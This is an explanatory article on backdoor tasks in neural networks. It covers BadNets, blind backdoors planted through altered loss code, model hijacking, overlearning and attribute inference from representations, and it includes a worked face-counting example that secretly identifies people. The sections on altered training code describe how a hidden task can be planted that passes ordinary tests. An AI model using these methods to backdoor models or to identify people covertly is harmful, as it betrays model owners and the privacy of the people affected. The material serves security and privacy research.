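# Backdoor tasks that reuse features a neural network learned for its main task

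## What a backdoor task is

A backdoor task is a second task that a neural network can perform, one that its owner or users did not intend or do not know of. For example, suppose a building manager uses a camera to track how busy the lobby is. A model counts the faces in each picture and returns one of five labels: "1", "2", "3", "4" or "5 or more". But if somebody turns off one particular pixel in the picture, the model uses the same labels to identify people. Four of the labels now stand for four particular people, and the fifth means that none of them is there. Someone who knows the code can use the label to tell who is in the lobby, while everyone else reads it as a head count, which may look slightly odd.

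In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) trained a model that does this. Its main task, the one its owner openly deploys it for, is counting, and its backdoor task is identifying the four people. Someone had to add the backdoor task by tampering with the training. In other cases, a person with the right access can get a second answer out of an ordinary model that nobody has tampered with.

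### How a network learns, and what its parts are

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, mostly weights. It takes in a picture as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function, so layer $i$ computes $a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$ from the previous layer's output. The network then produces one raw score, called a logit, for each possible label, so the face counter has five logits. The softmax function turns logits $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into positive numbers that add up to one, $p_i = e^{r_i} / \sum_j e^{r_j}$, and the system reports the label with the highest number. Many services return all these scores along with the label. The scores carry more information than the label, since two pictures can both be labelled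 "3" but have quite different scores for the other four labels.

To set the weights by training, the developer collects pictures with known labels and picks a loss, a number that is small when the network scores the right label highly and large when it does not. For each batch of pictures, the training code computes the loss and its gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The code repeats these steps many thousands of times, moving to the next batch each time. After training, the developer measures accuracy on pictures that were held back.

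This procedure allows for backdoor tasks in two ways. The loss depends only on the final scores, so it doesn't directly limit what the layers in between compute. The held-back pictures also test only the main task. A model that does something else when a particular pixel is off will still pass, because none of those pictures has that pixel off.

Researchers often split a network into two parts. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) writes a model as $M = C \circ E$. The encoder $E$ turns an input $x$ into a representation $z = E(x)$, the list of numbers that some layer computes, and the classifier $C$ turns $z$ into an answer. The split can be at any layer. Sometimes the two parts run on different devices. For example, a phone runs the encoder and sends only the representation, not the picture, to a server that runs the classifier.

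The cut also lets developers reuse models. The early layers of an image network tend to detect edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any image task. So a developer with little data can take a model someone else trained, replace its last layers and train those on the new task. This is called transfer learning. Fine-tuning means continuing to train existing weights on new data, usually with a smaller dataset and for a much shorter time. Either way, the developer needs much less computation and inherits whatever else the encoder has learned to compute.

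### The formal definition

Let $X$ be the set of inputs and $Y$ the set of labels. The main task is a mapping $m: X \to Y$, here from pictures to head counts. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a model $\theta^*$ backdoored if it also supports a second, adversarial task $m^*: X^* \to Y^*$. Written out, the two conditions are

$$\theta^*(x) = y \quad \text{for inputs } x \in X \setminus X^*,$$
$$\theta^*(x^*) = y^* \quad \text{for inputs } x^* \in X^*.$$

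A predicate $Bd$ indicates which condition applies, with a value of 1 for every input in $X^*$ and 0 for the rest. The trigger is the feature that $Bd$ detects. In the lobby, $Bd(x) = 1$ exactly when the chosen pixel is off. Two more functions describe how an attacker makes training examples. The first, $\mu$, turns an ordinary input into a triggered one by switching the pixel off. The second, $\nu$, gives the label the attacker wants for it, which is the person's code.

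The equals signs are an idealisation, because real models make mistakes on both tasks. Experimenters therefore report accuracy on each task. They also compare main-task accuracy with that of a clean model, because the owner would notice if adding the backdoor visibly lowered it.

To use a pixel trigger, the attacker or an accomplice must be able to alter the picture before the model gets it. Other triggers occur naturally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also built a classifier of film reviews that switches to the backdoor task whenever a review mentions a certain director, so reviewers can trigger it without knowing about the attack. In that case $X^*$ lies inside $X$. It has to be a small part of $X$ because the two tasks have different correct answers on the same inputs, and a common trigger would make the model perform badly on the main task.

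$Y^*$ must also lie within $Y$. When developers openly train one network for several tasks, they give each task its own output layer. An attacker who wants to stay hidden cannot add an output that the owner would see, so the backdoor task has to reuse the main task's labels. Five labels are enough to represent four people and "nobody", but not twenty people if the attacker can read only the label.

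### From one wrong label to a whole task

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to read handwritten digits and added to its training data copies of digits with a bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident. Across all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. A second network, trained to recognise US road signs, read more than 90% of stop signs as speed limits when the image carried a small sticker. It made the same mistake with a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a yellow Post-it note on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards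 institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists this as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

In the classic backdoor, every triggered input gets the same wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov write this as $|Y^*| = 1$ and describe all earlier work that way. This is nearly right, but Gu and colleagues also tested an "all-to-all" attack, in which a triggered digit $i$ is labeled $i + 1$, so the output varies with the input. That attack still only relabels an answer the network has already computed. Naming the person in the lobby requires information that counting people does not, and needing such extra information seems a better sign of a different task than the number of labels.

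Replacing a fixed wrong label with a second task also changes the purpose of the attack, from making the model fail on demand to making it work for someone other than its owner. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, treat the classic backdoor as a special case of this broader attack, which they call model hijacking, and give two motives for it. The attacker can make the owner answerable for an illegal or unethical service that the owner unknowingly runs, or can avoid paying for computing. At the time, hosting a model with Google in Europe cost between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour.

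Such attacks are somewhat hard to place in standard taxonomies. For models that classify or predict, Vassilev and colleagues class backdoor poisoning as a violation of integrity, in which the system gives wrong outputs, and put privacy attacks in a separate group. The lobby camera example belongs partly to both groups, because the attacker uses the methods of a backdoor attack and the people in the picture lose their privacy.

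### Planted tasks and latent tasks

The face counter has a planted task, which someone added on purpose during training. A latent task is one that an untampered model can perform because of what it learned for its main task. Song and Shmatikov found that a network trained only to tell the gender of a face also learned to recognise race and even identity, an effect they named overlearning. The most recent work targets latent tasks directly. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) got a filter that flags images as "not safe for work" to sort faces by ethnicity, without changing its training or its weights. The paper describes this as activating a backdoor instead of installing one.

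An attacker who plants a task may leave traces in the data, the code or the weights that a defender might find. A latent task can exist even when the vendor is honest and the data and code are clean, so an auditor could verify every step of the training and learn nothing about the risk.

It also shows where the formal definition no longer applies. A latent task needs no trigger, because the model runs as usual and the attacker does the extra work outside it. *SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) identifies people with an emotion-recognition model by comparing its scores for an unknown face with its scores for known faces and picking the closest match. The number of people doesn't depend on the number of emotions, so $Y^*$ need not lie within $Y$. Cerreta and Costa do keep $Y^*$ within $Y$, since they read the second answer from the model's own labels. They also lay a computed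 mask over each picture, which works rather like a trigger, except that the model was never trained to respond to it.

Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, train classifiers that have a second task but no trigger, which is unusual for a planted task. Every set of scores gives the right answer to the main task and also encodes a sensitive attribute, such as race. The second task counts as planted here because someone trained the classifiers to do it.

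### Who the attacker may be

Attackers differ in what they can change and what they can see. Among those who plant a task, a supplier of code has the least information. Machine-learning projects borrow heavily from open-source libraries, and in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker alters only the few lines that compute the loss. This attacker knows the task and the general kind of data, but never sees the training pictures, the training run or the finished model. At most, they may see the model's published results, such as attendance figures on a dashboard. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a review of the field, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) note that this route requires the least of the attacker and could reach the most victims.

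A supplier of data controls only some of the training examples. Salem and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the target model. Their attacker adds examples of the second task to the training data, disguised to look like the owner's data. After the owner trains the model on them, the attacker queries it with inputs disguised in the same way. Any project that pools data from many parties is vulnerable to this attack.

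The model vendor has far more power. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who specifies the architecture and pays someone else to train the model. The trainer may add data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture. The customer then checks the model on validation images the trainer has not seen, so it has to perform well on its main task. A vendor can also put a backdoored model in a public repository for others to build on.

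Some vendors go on receiving results after the sale. The attacker that Malekzadeh and colleagues have in mind is a service provider who trains the classifier and afterwards sees only the scores that users send back. Users may run the model on their own devices and inspect every weight. (These authors call that a "white-box" view, meaning the user's. Most security papers use the phrase for an attacker who can see inside the model.)

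With latent tasks, the attacker arrives after training is over. Cerreta and Costa define an outside user as someone who can send inputs and read outputs but cannot influence the training, look inside the model or watch other people's queries. In Ghorbel and colleagues' version, the outside user sees the logits and needs at least one labelled example for each class of the second task, such as one photograph of each person to be identified. How much such a user can learn is in dispute. Malekzadeh and colleagues report that the outputs of normally trained classifiers reveal little about sensitive attributes, while Ghorbel and colleagues identify people from logits well above chance. The answer probably depends on how many scores the model returns and how close the second task is to the first.

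Someone who receives representations is better placed to infer a sensitive attribute. A phone might send a server the representation $z$ instead of the picture, to keep the picture private. The server's operator can then run the same encoder on their own labelled pictures, train a small model to predict the attribute from the representations, and apply that model to what the phone sends. Song and Shmatikov tested this attack and another in which the attacker holds the whole model and fine-tunes it for the new task.

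That attacker can be the model's rightful owner. Ghorbel and colleagues imagine an authority that buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor for its street cameras, then uses the model's internal features to track members of a minority. Because the authority changes neither the model nor the video, the vendor's paperwork would still be accurate if an inspector asked to see it.

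## Why a network learns more than its task requires

Latent tasks exist because of overlearning, which Song and Shmatikov found in gender classifiers. They define an overlearned model as one that recognises attributes that are outside its training objective and sensitive for privacy or bias reasons. These attributes are neither finer nor coarser versions of the model's labels. They also do not correlate with the labels, so a gender classifier that had only learned that most of the women in its training data were Asian would not count.

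### Reading attributes from the last layer

Song and Shmatikov trained ordinary models on seven datasets and then acted as the server's operator, who receives only representations. They trained an attack model, a small network with two hidden layers, to predict the attribute $s$ from $z$, the representation in the main model's last hidden layer. For this they used a separate set of labelled examples, half the size of the main model's training set. In the face models, the last hidden layer reduces a picture of 50 by 50 pixels to 64 numbers, which leaves little room for detail.

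The table gives the accuracy of the attack in per cent, next to the accuracy of always guessing the most common value.

| Input | Main task | Attribute inferred | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (UTKFace) | Gender | Race | 42.5 | 62.2 |
| Faces (FaceScrub) | Gender | Identity, 500 people | 1.4 | 33.7 |
| Scenes | Indoor or outdoor | Type of scene | 1.4 | 31.0 |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author, 151 people | 6.9 | 38.5 |
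| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author, 137 people | 15.9 | 33.1 |
| Medical records | Mortality risk index above zero | Age band | 16.0 | 32.5 |
| Heads cropped from photos | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | 68.5 | 88.0 |

Race is the clearest example, because identity and scene type are finer versions of the labels, despite the definition. A person's identity determines their gender, and a kitchen is always indoors. But the gender label explains very little of the attack's success at identifying people. Someone who knew only a person's correct gender could do no better than guess the most common man or woman in the dataset, which would be right at most 2.8% of the time, compared with 33.7% for the attack.

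These figures depend on the attacker's data as well as the model, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a representation is safe. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of attack on a standard image classifier and got an accuracy of only 0.500. They then inferred how common the attribute was in the model's training data, used that to build a balanced set of examples for the attack, and reached 0.894.

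Song and Shmatikov also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race and tested them on faces of four races: White, Black, Asian and Indian. The attack still inferred race with an accuracy between 60.8% and 62.0%, depending on the race used for training, compared with 62.2% for the classifier trained on all four. A link between race and gender in the training data cannot be the cause, because each of these classifiers was trained on only one race. Apparently, the features that help distinguish men from women within one race also vary between races. Another possible explanation is that the training faces hardly mattered.

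### Early layers are general

If early layers are useful for almost any image task, a network that classifies gender and one that classifies race should have similar early layers. Researchers can check this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

To compute it, one runs the same $n$ images through both networks. Let $X$ hold the activations of one layer in the first network, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold the same for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean, $XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of how similar the first network's activations are for every pair of images, and $YY^\top$ is the same table for the second network. CKA compares the two tables:

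$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, the result is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Scaling all activations by the same factor does not change it. Neither does renumbering the neurons, which is useful because two networks can compute the same features in a different order.

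Kornblith and colleagues found that early layers, but not later ones, are similar in networks trained on different datasets. Song and Shmatikov applied the same similarity measure to networks trained on different tasks, comparing a gender classifier with a race classifier, and another gender classifier with an identity classifier. In both pairs the lower layers were very similar, and the similarity appeared early in training. In the second pair the higher layers were also similar, which is consistent with the high rate at which people could be identified from the gender classifier. Ghorbel and colleagues also report a positive correlation between the features of emotion-recognition and face-recognition networks.

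CKA is a limited measure for this question, though, because it gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If activations vary little along a direction that carries race, that direction would hardly change the score, even if an attacker could read race from it. Two networks may also be alike for reasons unrelated to training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on artificial images to recognise shape, texture or colour, and compared their upper layers with a related measure. Each trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network trained on a different feature.

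### Varied data may force general features

A gender classifier's early layers pick up information about race because they learn general features. This doesn't explain why the information is still present in the last hidden layer, since the network could have discarded everything except gender by then.

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a network learns more than its task requires because its training data is complex. They cite theoretical work on large networks that found training favours simple solutions when each class contains few distinct groups of inputs. A class like "women" contains a separate group for every woman in the dataset. With more groups, the network needs more complex features to give them all the same label, and those features may be general enough to serve other tasks.

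One test compared a gender classifier trained on faces of 50 people with another trained on faces of 500, using the same number of pictures and the same settings. Measured by CKA, the 50-person classifier's representations stayed closer to those of the random network it started from. So more varied data moves a network further from its starting point. But the conjecture also predicts that the 500-person classifier reveals more about identity or race. The experiment doesn't measure that, and distance from the starting point is only a proxy for it.

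Related evidence suggests that the last layer keeps some of the structure of the data. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until the representations of images with the same label had almost collapsed into each other. A clustering algorithm that used no labels could still recover the ten original classes from the small differences that remained. This isn't overlearning in the strict sense, because the original classes are finer versions of the five labels. But it suggests that a network can fit its labels almost perfectly and still keep distinctions that the labels ignore.

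### Large networks keep inputs apart

Ghorbel and colleagues blame the size of the network and suggest two ways size could matter. A network with more parameters than its task needs has spare capacity to learn features irrelevant to the task. A large network may also keep different inputs apart simply because it maps them to long lists of numbers, even if it has learned nothing useful about them.

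To test the effect of size, Ghorbel and colleagues trained emotion-recognition networks of four designs at between 0.25 and 2.5 times their normal width (the number of channels in each layer), then tried to identify people from each network. Identification was generally more accurate with wider networks. In a simple convolutional network, accuracy at recognising people from the emotion dataset rose by about 13% as width increased to 1.25 times normal, then levelled off. In MobileNet, a compact design for phones, it rose steadily, by up to 6%. In ResNet-9, it rose by only 2% on that dataset but by 9% on a different set of faces. Ghorbel and colleagues take this as a sign that wider networks have extra capacity to learn. However, if the attacker reads a hidden layer, a wider network also provides more numbers to compare, which could help even if the network had learned nothing extra.

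For tasks unrelated to the main one, they favour the second mechanism and point to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma states that a linear map $f$ can take $n$ points from a space with many dimensions into one with far fewer while almost preserving the distance between every two points $u$ and $v$:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2 \le \lVert f(u)-f(v)\rVert^2 \le (1+\varepsilon)\lVert u-v\rVert^2$$

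The number of dimensions the lemma requires grows only with $\log n / \varepsilon^2$, and a suitably scaled random map usually works. Ghorbel and colleagues concede that the lemma cannot strictly explain the behaviour of neural networks, because they are not linear. They also cite a 2016 proof by Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein for networks with random weights. Such networks preserve much of the geometry of their inputs, and they pull inputs together more when the angle between them is small. If pictures of the same person point in similar directions, a random network will tend to group them.

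Ghorbel and colleagues then attacked a ResNet18, a common image network, with random, untrained weights. Handwritten digits still formed distinct clusters in its representations. In a smaller convolutional network, matching hidden features identified people in the emotion dataset 67% of the time, against 1.1% for guessing, and read digits 80% of the time, against 10%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, it was correct only 5% of the time, against 1%.

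The identity figure is striking because Ghorbel and colleagues' trained emotion networks of the same type reached only about 33% to 40% on similar tests, though the set-ups may differ. It also needs some caution. They describe the network as randomly initialised in the caption but as trained on the emotion dataset in the column headings, which may be left over from neighbouring tables. The dataset consists of video clips from 123 people, and frames of one person probably share lighting, hair and clothing, so comparing raw pixels might also identify people quite well.

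### Is it really learning?

If an untrained network distinguishes between people about as well as a trained one, "overlearning" is a misleading name for at least part of the leak, because the attacker is reading information that was already in the image and that the network never discarded.

A network computes its representation $z$ from the input $x$, so $z$ cannot contain more information about an attribute $s$ than $x$ does. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, $I(z; s) \le I(x; s)$. A sufficiently powerful attack model can recover any property that is computable from its input, so its accuracy means little without a baseline, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. However, training can make an attribute such as race easier for a small attack model with limited data to extract, and in that sense a network might "learn" it.

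Two controls would show whether training has made an attribute more accessible. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, recommends running the same attack on an untrained copy of the network and on the raw input. If the attack works clearly better on the trained network than on either control, training has made the attribute more accessible. If it works just as well on the untrained copy, the network's design preserves the attribute without training. If it works just as well on the raw input, the attacker didn't need the network.

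Rahbar applied both controls to an attack that uses a network's encoding of a brain scan to infer which hospital or laboratory made the scan. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.948 on a network trained on about 41,000 scans. It scored 0.956 on an untrained copy and 0.95 on the scan itself, shrunk to 12 by 12 by 12 points, so its success is not evidence that training taught the network to recognise scanners. Training gave no reliable advantage in predicting sex, age or autism diagnosis either, although all the networks predicted these weakly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports a similar result for a network that designs molecules. Every tested property of a molecule could be predicted almost as well from an untrained version as from the trained one, with scores within 0.036.

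But random networks don't preserve every attribute. In a second experiment, Rahbar used records of which brain regions are active together. The raw records explained about half of the variation in people's ages ($R^2 = 0.507$). After random layers, they explained almost none of it, while the scanning site remained partly readable even after five random layers. So the distance-preserving account explains only some attributes, and each attribute needs its own control.

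Hermann and Lampinen give the most detailed account of what training changes. They could read shape, texture and colour from the upper layers of untrained networks well above chance. Training a network on one of these features usually made that feature easier to read. The other two became harder to read but stayed above chance. On this evidence, irrelevant features are present before training, and training only partly removes them. But in a separate experiment with strings of zeros and ones, when a feature took several steps to compute, they could read it reliably only if the network was using it for its task. If recognising a person across different poses and lighting also takes several steps, a network that reveals identity in varied photographs has probably learned something relevant to identity during training.

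Song and Shmatikov compare their attack with majority guessing. This rules out luck, but not the possibility that an untrained network would leak identity as well. Their one-race experiment doesn't settle this either. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the FaceScrub gender classifier to recognise identity from a small set of pictures, and it beat a network trained from scratch on the same pictures by 7 to 15 percentage points. There was practically no such gain on medical records. Given the face result, training on gender probably contributes to the identity leak, but it is unclear how much of the 33.7% it accounts for.

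Experiments on text need their own version of the raw-input control, because people's favourite words and spellings might identify them without any network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses counts of three-to-five-character sequences in the text as a baseline for what a language model's hidden layers reveal. It also trains the attack model on shuffled labels as a check. If accuracy on held-out examples is still high, it comes from the balance of the labels or the fitting procedure and isn't evidence about the representation.

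An attacker can read the attribute whether training added the signal or it came straight from the input, but the difference matters to someone trying to prevent the leak. As Rahbar argues, cleaner training data or a different objective could keep out a signal that training had added. If the signal comes straight from the input, somebody has to remove it deliberately.

### What large pretrained encoders reveal

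The networks that Song and Shmatikov attacked were small, and each had one narrow task. Many developers now take a large encoder that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images and use it frozen, without changing its weights. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested four such encoders on faces, though none of the encoders had been trained to recognise people. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and SSCD was trained to detect copied pictures.

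Their test is stricter than picking one person from 500. The attack model has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and it has never seen that person before. George and colleagues set its threshold so that only about one in 10,000 pairs of different people would pass. On one set of celebrity photographs, the attack then accepted 19.8% of genuine pairs using CLIP's representations, and between 5.7% and 9.8% using those of the other three. With ArcFace, a dedicated face-recognition model, it accepted 94.0%. On a second set, the figures were 14.1% for CLIP, 1.6% to 5.6% for the others and 79.6% for ArcFace. (The first set had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000 exactly.)

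George and colleagues conclude that these encoders reveal little about identity. They work at Persona, an identity-verification company, and present such encoders as a way to detect fraud where privacy rules restrict face recognition. Their threshold suits a system that makes billions of comparisons. An attacker who wants to know which of a dozen coworkers appears in a picture can tolerate far more errors, so the results don't rule out substantial leakage in a small group.

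A representation can also reveal things other than identity. When George and colleagues tried to rebuild faces from the representations, a face-recognition model almost never matched the results to the right person. But *TrustCLIP* (2026) shows that an image generator can use CLIP's frozen features to produce pictures that reveal private information. The two findings may well be consistent, because a rebuilt picture can show what was happening without getting the face right. Without rebuilding the picture, *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) recovers tags and coherent descriptions of images from compressed representations, including those of commercial encoders from Google (Gemini) and Cohere.

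Encoders can also reveal whose data they were trained on, which is a different leak from attribute inference. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios et al., 2025) studied image and text encoders that many people or tasks share. Each person might, for example, have a separate photo-tagging classifier on top of the same encoder. Such an encoder tends to give related representations to examples from the same person or topic. The attack measures how related they are to infer whether that person's photographs, or posts on that topic, were in the training data. It worked even with examples the encoder had never seen, though it worked much better with the training examples.

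## Training a second task into a model

An attacker can train a second task into a network instead of relying on what the network happens to learn. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so an attacker who can change how the code computes the loss can make the network learn the second task while it trains on the owner's computers.

Attacks through training code predate the face counter. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017), which Shmatikov co-wrote, describes a client who runs someone else's training code on private data. The supplier of the code sees neither the data nor the training run, and sees the model only after the client publishes it. The code hides some of the private data in the model so that the supplier can extract it later. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also assume that the supplier can't see the data or the training run, but their code trains the model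 to do a new task.

### What the altered code does

For each batch of pictures, the altered code first computes the main task's loss as usual, here written $\ell_m$. It then uses $\mu$ to make a triggered copy of the batch, in which the chosen pixel is off, and $\nu$ to give each copy the label the attacker wants. It runs the copies through the same network, computes a second loss $\ell_{m^*}$, and returns a weighted sum of the two:

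$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$$

The rest of the training program works as before. The optimiser lowers whatever number it receives, and this number is small only when the network does both tasks well. The triggered pictures exist only in memory, while the step runs, so someone who searched the dataset for tampering would find nothing. (The attacker can also add a third loss that trains the model to evade detectors.)

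Ordinary software tests would probably miss the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the three most popular code repositories built on PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, and found that their tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attack slows training because each altered batch needs one more forward pass through the network and two more backward passes to compute gradients. To save time, the attack can start only once the main loss has nearly stopped falling, or alter only some batches. When it altered one batch in ten, and only half the inputs in each of those batches, a film-review classifier scored 90.4% to 91.2% on its main task, compared with 90.7% to 91.4% without the attack.

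The attacker's labels can be harder to get than the trigger. If every triggered picture gets the same label, $\nu$ is trivial. If the second task is to name people, the code needs the identity of the person in each training picture, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could read this from the picture's metadata or run its own classifier. The first option works only if the owner keeps names with the pictures, and the second requires hiding a face recogniser in the code, which is much more than a few altered lines. The owner's data must also include the people the attacker cares about, because $\mu$ only alters existing pictures, and an attacker who never sees the data cannot check whether it does.

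### Balancing the two losses

The attack's success depends on the weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$. If $\alpha_1$ is too small, the network never learns the second task, and if it is too large, the main task suffers and the owner may notice. An attacker who controls the training can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker gets only one attempt, without having seen the data or the network.

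So the altered code chooses the weights itself during training, with the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). The mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, made it practical for large networks. The code computes a separate gradient $g_i = \nabla \ell_i$ for each task, then looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

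$$\min_{\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k} \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i g_i \Big\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1 \text{ and } \alpha_i \ge 0$$

In plain gradient descent, the optimiser changes the network's weights by $-\eta d$, where $d$ is the resulting sum and $\eta$ is a small step size. This changes the loss of task $i$ by about $-\eta \, (g_i \cdot d)$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that loss, so the task improves when $g_i \cdot d$ is positive.

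For two tasks there is a direct formula for the first task's weight:

$$\alpha = \frac{(g_2 - g_1) \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert^2}$$

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the code uses 0 or 1 instead. The second task gets $1 - \alpha$.

Take a network with only two adjustable numbers, and suppose the gradients are $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (0, 2)$. The numerator is $(-1, 2) \cdot (0, 2) = 4$ and the denominator is $1 + 4 = 5$, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined gradient is

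$$d = 0.8\,(1, 0) + 0.2\,(0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4).$$

The weighted sum's dot product with each gradient is 0.8, so a small step in that direction improves both tasks equally. With equal weights, the sum would be $(0.5, 1)$ and the dot products 0.5 and 2, so the second task would improve four times as fast as the first. The rule prevents this imbalance by giving less weight to the longer gradient.

Equal weights would still have helped both tasks in that example, because the gradients don't oppose each other. Now let $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 1)$. Equal weights give a combined gradient of $(-0.5, 0.5)$, whose dot product with $g_1$ is $-0.5$, so the step would make the first task worse. The formula gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and a combined gradient of $(0.1, 0.3)$, whose dot product with each gradient is 0.1, so both tasks improve, though slowly.

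If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest sum is zero and training stops. Sener and Koltun explain that the shortest sum either gives a direction that improves every task or is zero, in which case the network has reached a "Pareto stationary" point. Such a point need not be Pareto optimal, because another setting of the weights may do at least as well on every task and better on one.

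The guarantee is weaker in real training. The code estimates the gradients from a single batch, and it may reuse old values of $\alpha$ to save time. Some optimisers also rescale each component of the gradient, which can turn the step away from the direction MGDA computed. Adam, which the face-counting experiment used, is one of them.

### Counting faces and naming people

For the face counter, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used PIPA, a collection of photographs of 2,356 people with tags identifying who appears in each. They cropped each photograph to a square around the tagged faces and divided the collection into 22,424 training pictures and 2,444 test pictures, with the same people in both. Each picture's label was the number of people tagged in it, from "1" to "5 or more". Because 14,081 of the training pictures showed a single face, the training program sampled pictures of larger groups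 more often than their share of the training set.

The researchers started with a ResNet18 pretrained on other images, replaced its last layer with a five-output layer, and trained the network for ten passes through the data. For the second task, they picked four people at random from those with more than 90 pictures each. More than 22,000 of the training pictures showed none of the four, so a network could have achieved a low loss on the second task by always predicting "nobody". To prevent this, the code divided each picture's loss by the number of pictures with the same label, so missing one of the four raised the loss much more than mistaking someone else for one of them.

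Counting accuracy fell from 87.3% in the clean model to 86.9% in the backdoored one. When the pixel was off, the backdoored model identified the four people with 62% accuracy, compared with 4% for the clean model.

An owner who saw 86.9% accuracy on the counting task instead of 87.3% would have no reason to suspect anything, since different training runs of the same network often differ by that much. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the 62% as accuracy at recognising the four targeted people, which suggests they counted only pictures of those four or gave each label equal weight. As ordinary accuracy on all the pictures, 62% would be a poor result, because a model that always answered "nobody" would be right more than 98% of the time if the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

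Random guessing among the five codes would be right 20% of the time. This is a better baseline than the clean model's 4%, which is low because that model still counts when the pixel is off, and its counts rarely match the codes for people. The backdoored model clearly beats 20% as well, so its labels carry information about identity.

How useful this is to a spy depends on the false-alarm rate, for which there is no figure. Suppose the model is given 1,000 pictures in the same proportions as the training data. At most 19 of them show one of the four people, and at 62% accuracy the model would name about 12 correctly. If it also named someone by mistake in 10% of the other 981, a rate invented for this example, it would raise 98 false alarms, and only about one alarm in nine would be right. The code's loss weighting does push the model towards naming people. Alarms would be right much more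 often in a lobby that the four people cross every day, especially if the attacker can combine several pictures.

The model learned to recognise four particular people from dozens of labelled pictures of each, so the result does not show that it can recognise anyone else. Adding a fifth person would mean training it again. PIPA's pictures come from photo albums, so a person may wear the same clothes or stand in the same place in several pictures. The crop around a group leaves some of the clothing and background visible, and the model may have used these as well as the faces.

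### Adding and multiplying digits

The same attack works much better on a simpler problem. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put pairs of handwritten digits side by side to make 60,000 images of two-digit numbers, and trained a convolutional network to label each image with its number, from 0 to 99. They also planted two backdoor tasks. The network adds the digits when one pattern of pixels appears in the lower left corner, and multiplies them when a different pattern appears there. An image of 73 is labelled 73 with no pattern, 10 with the first pattern and 21 with the second. They suggest that a bank using such a network to read cheques could record the wrong amount.

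The backdoored network read 96.0% of numbers correctly, compared with 95.8% for the clean network. It was right on 95.2% of additions and 95.5% of multiplications, while the clean network was right on about 10% of additions and 1% of multiplications. Most of that 10% comes from single-digit numbers, for which the sum of the digits is the number itself.

This shows that one network can hold several planted tasks and choose between them by trigger. It is weaker evidence that a network can gain new abilities this way, because the attacker's label depends only on the correct label. A network that has already read 73 needs only the trigger from the image to answer 21. In that respect the calculator is closer to the "all-to-all" attack of Gu and colleagues, which relabelled each digit as the next one, than to the face counter, which has to extract information that the head count does not contain.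 That difference probably explains part of the gap between 95% and 62%, along with the small number of pictures of each target.

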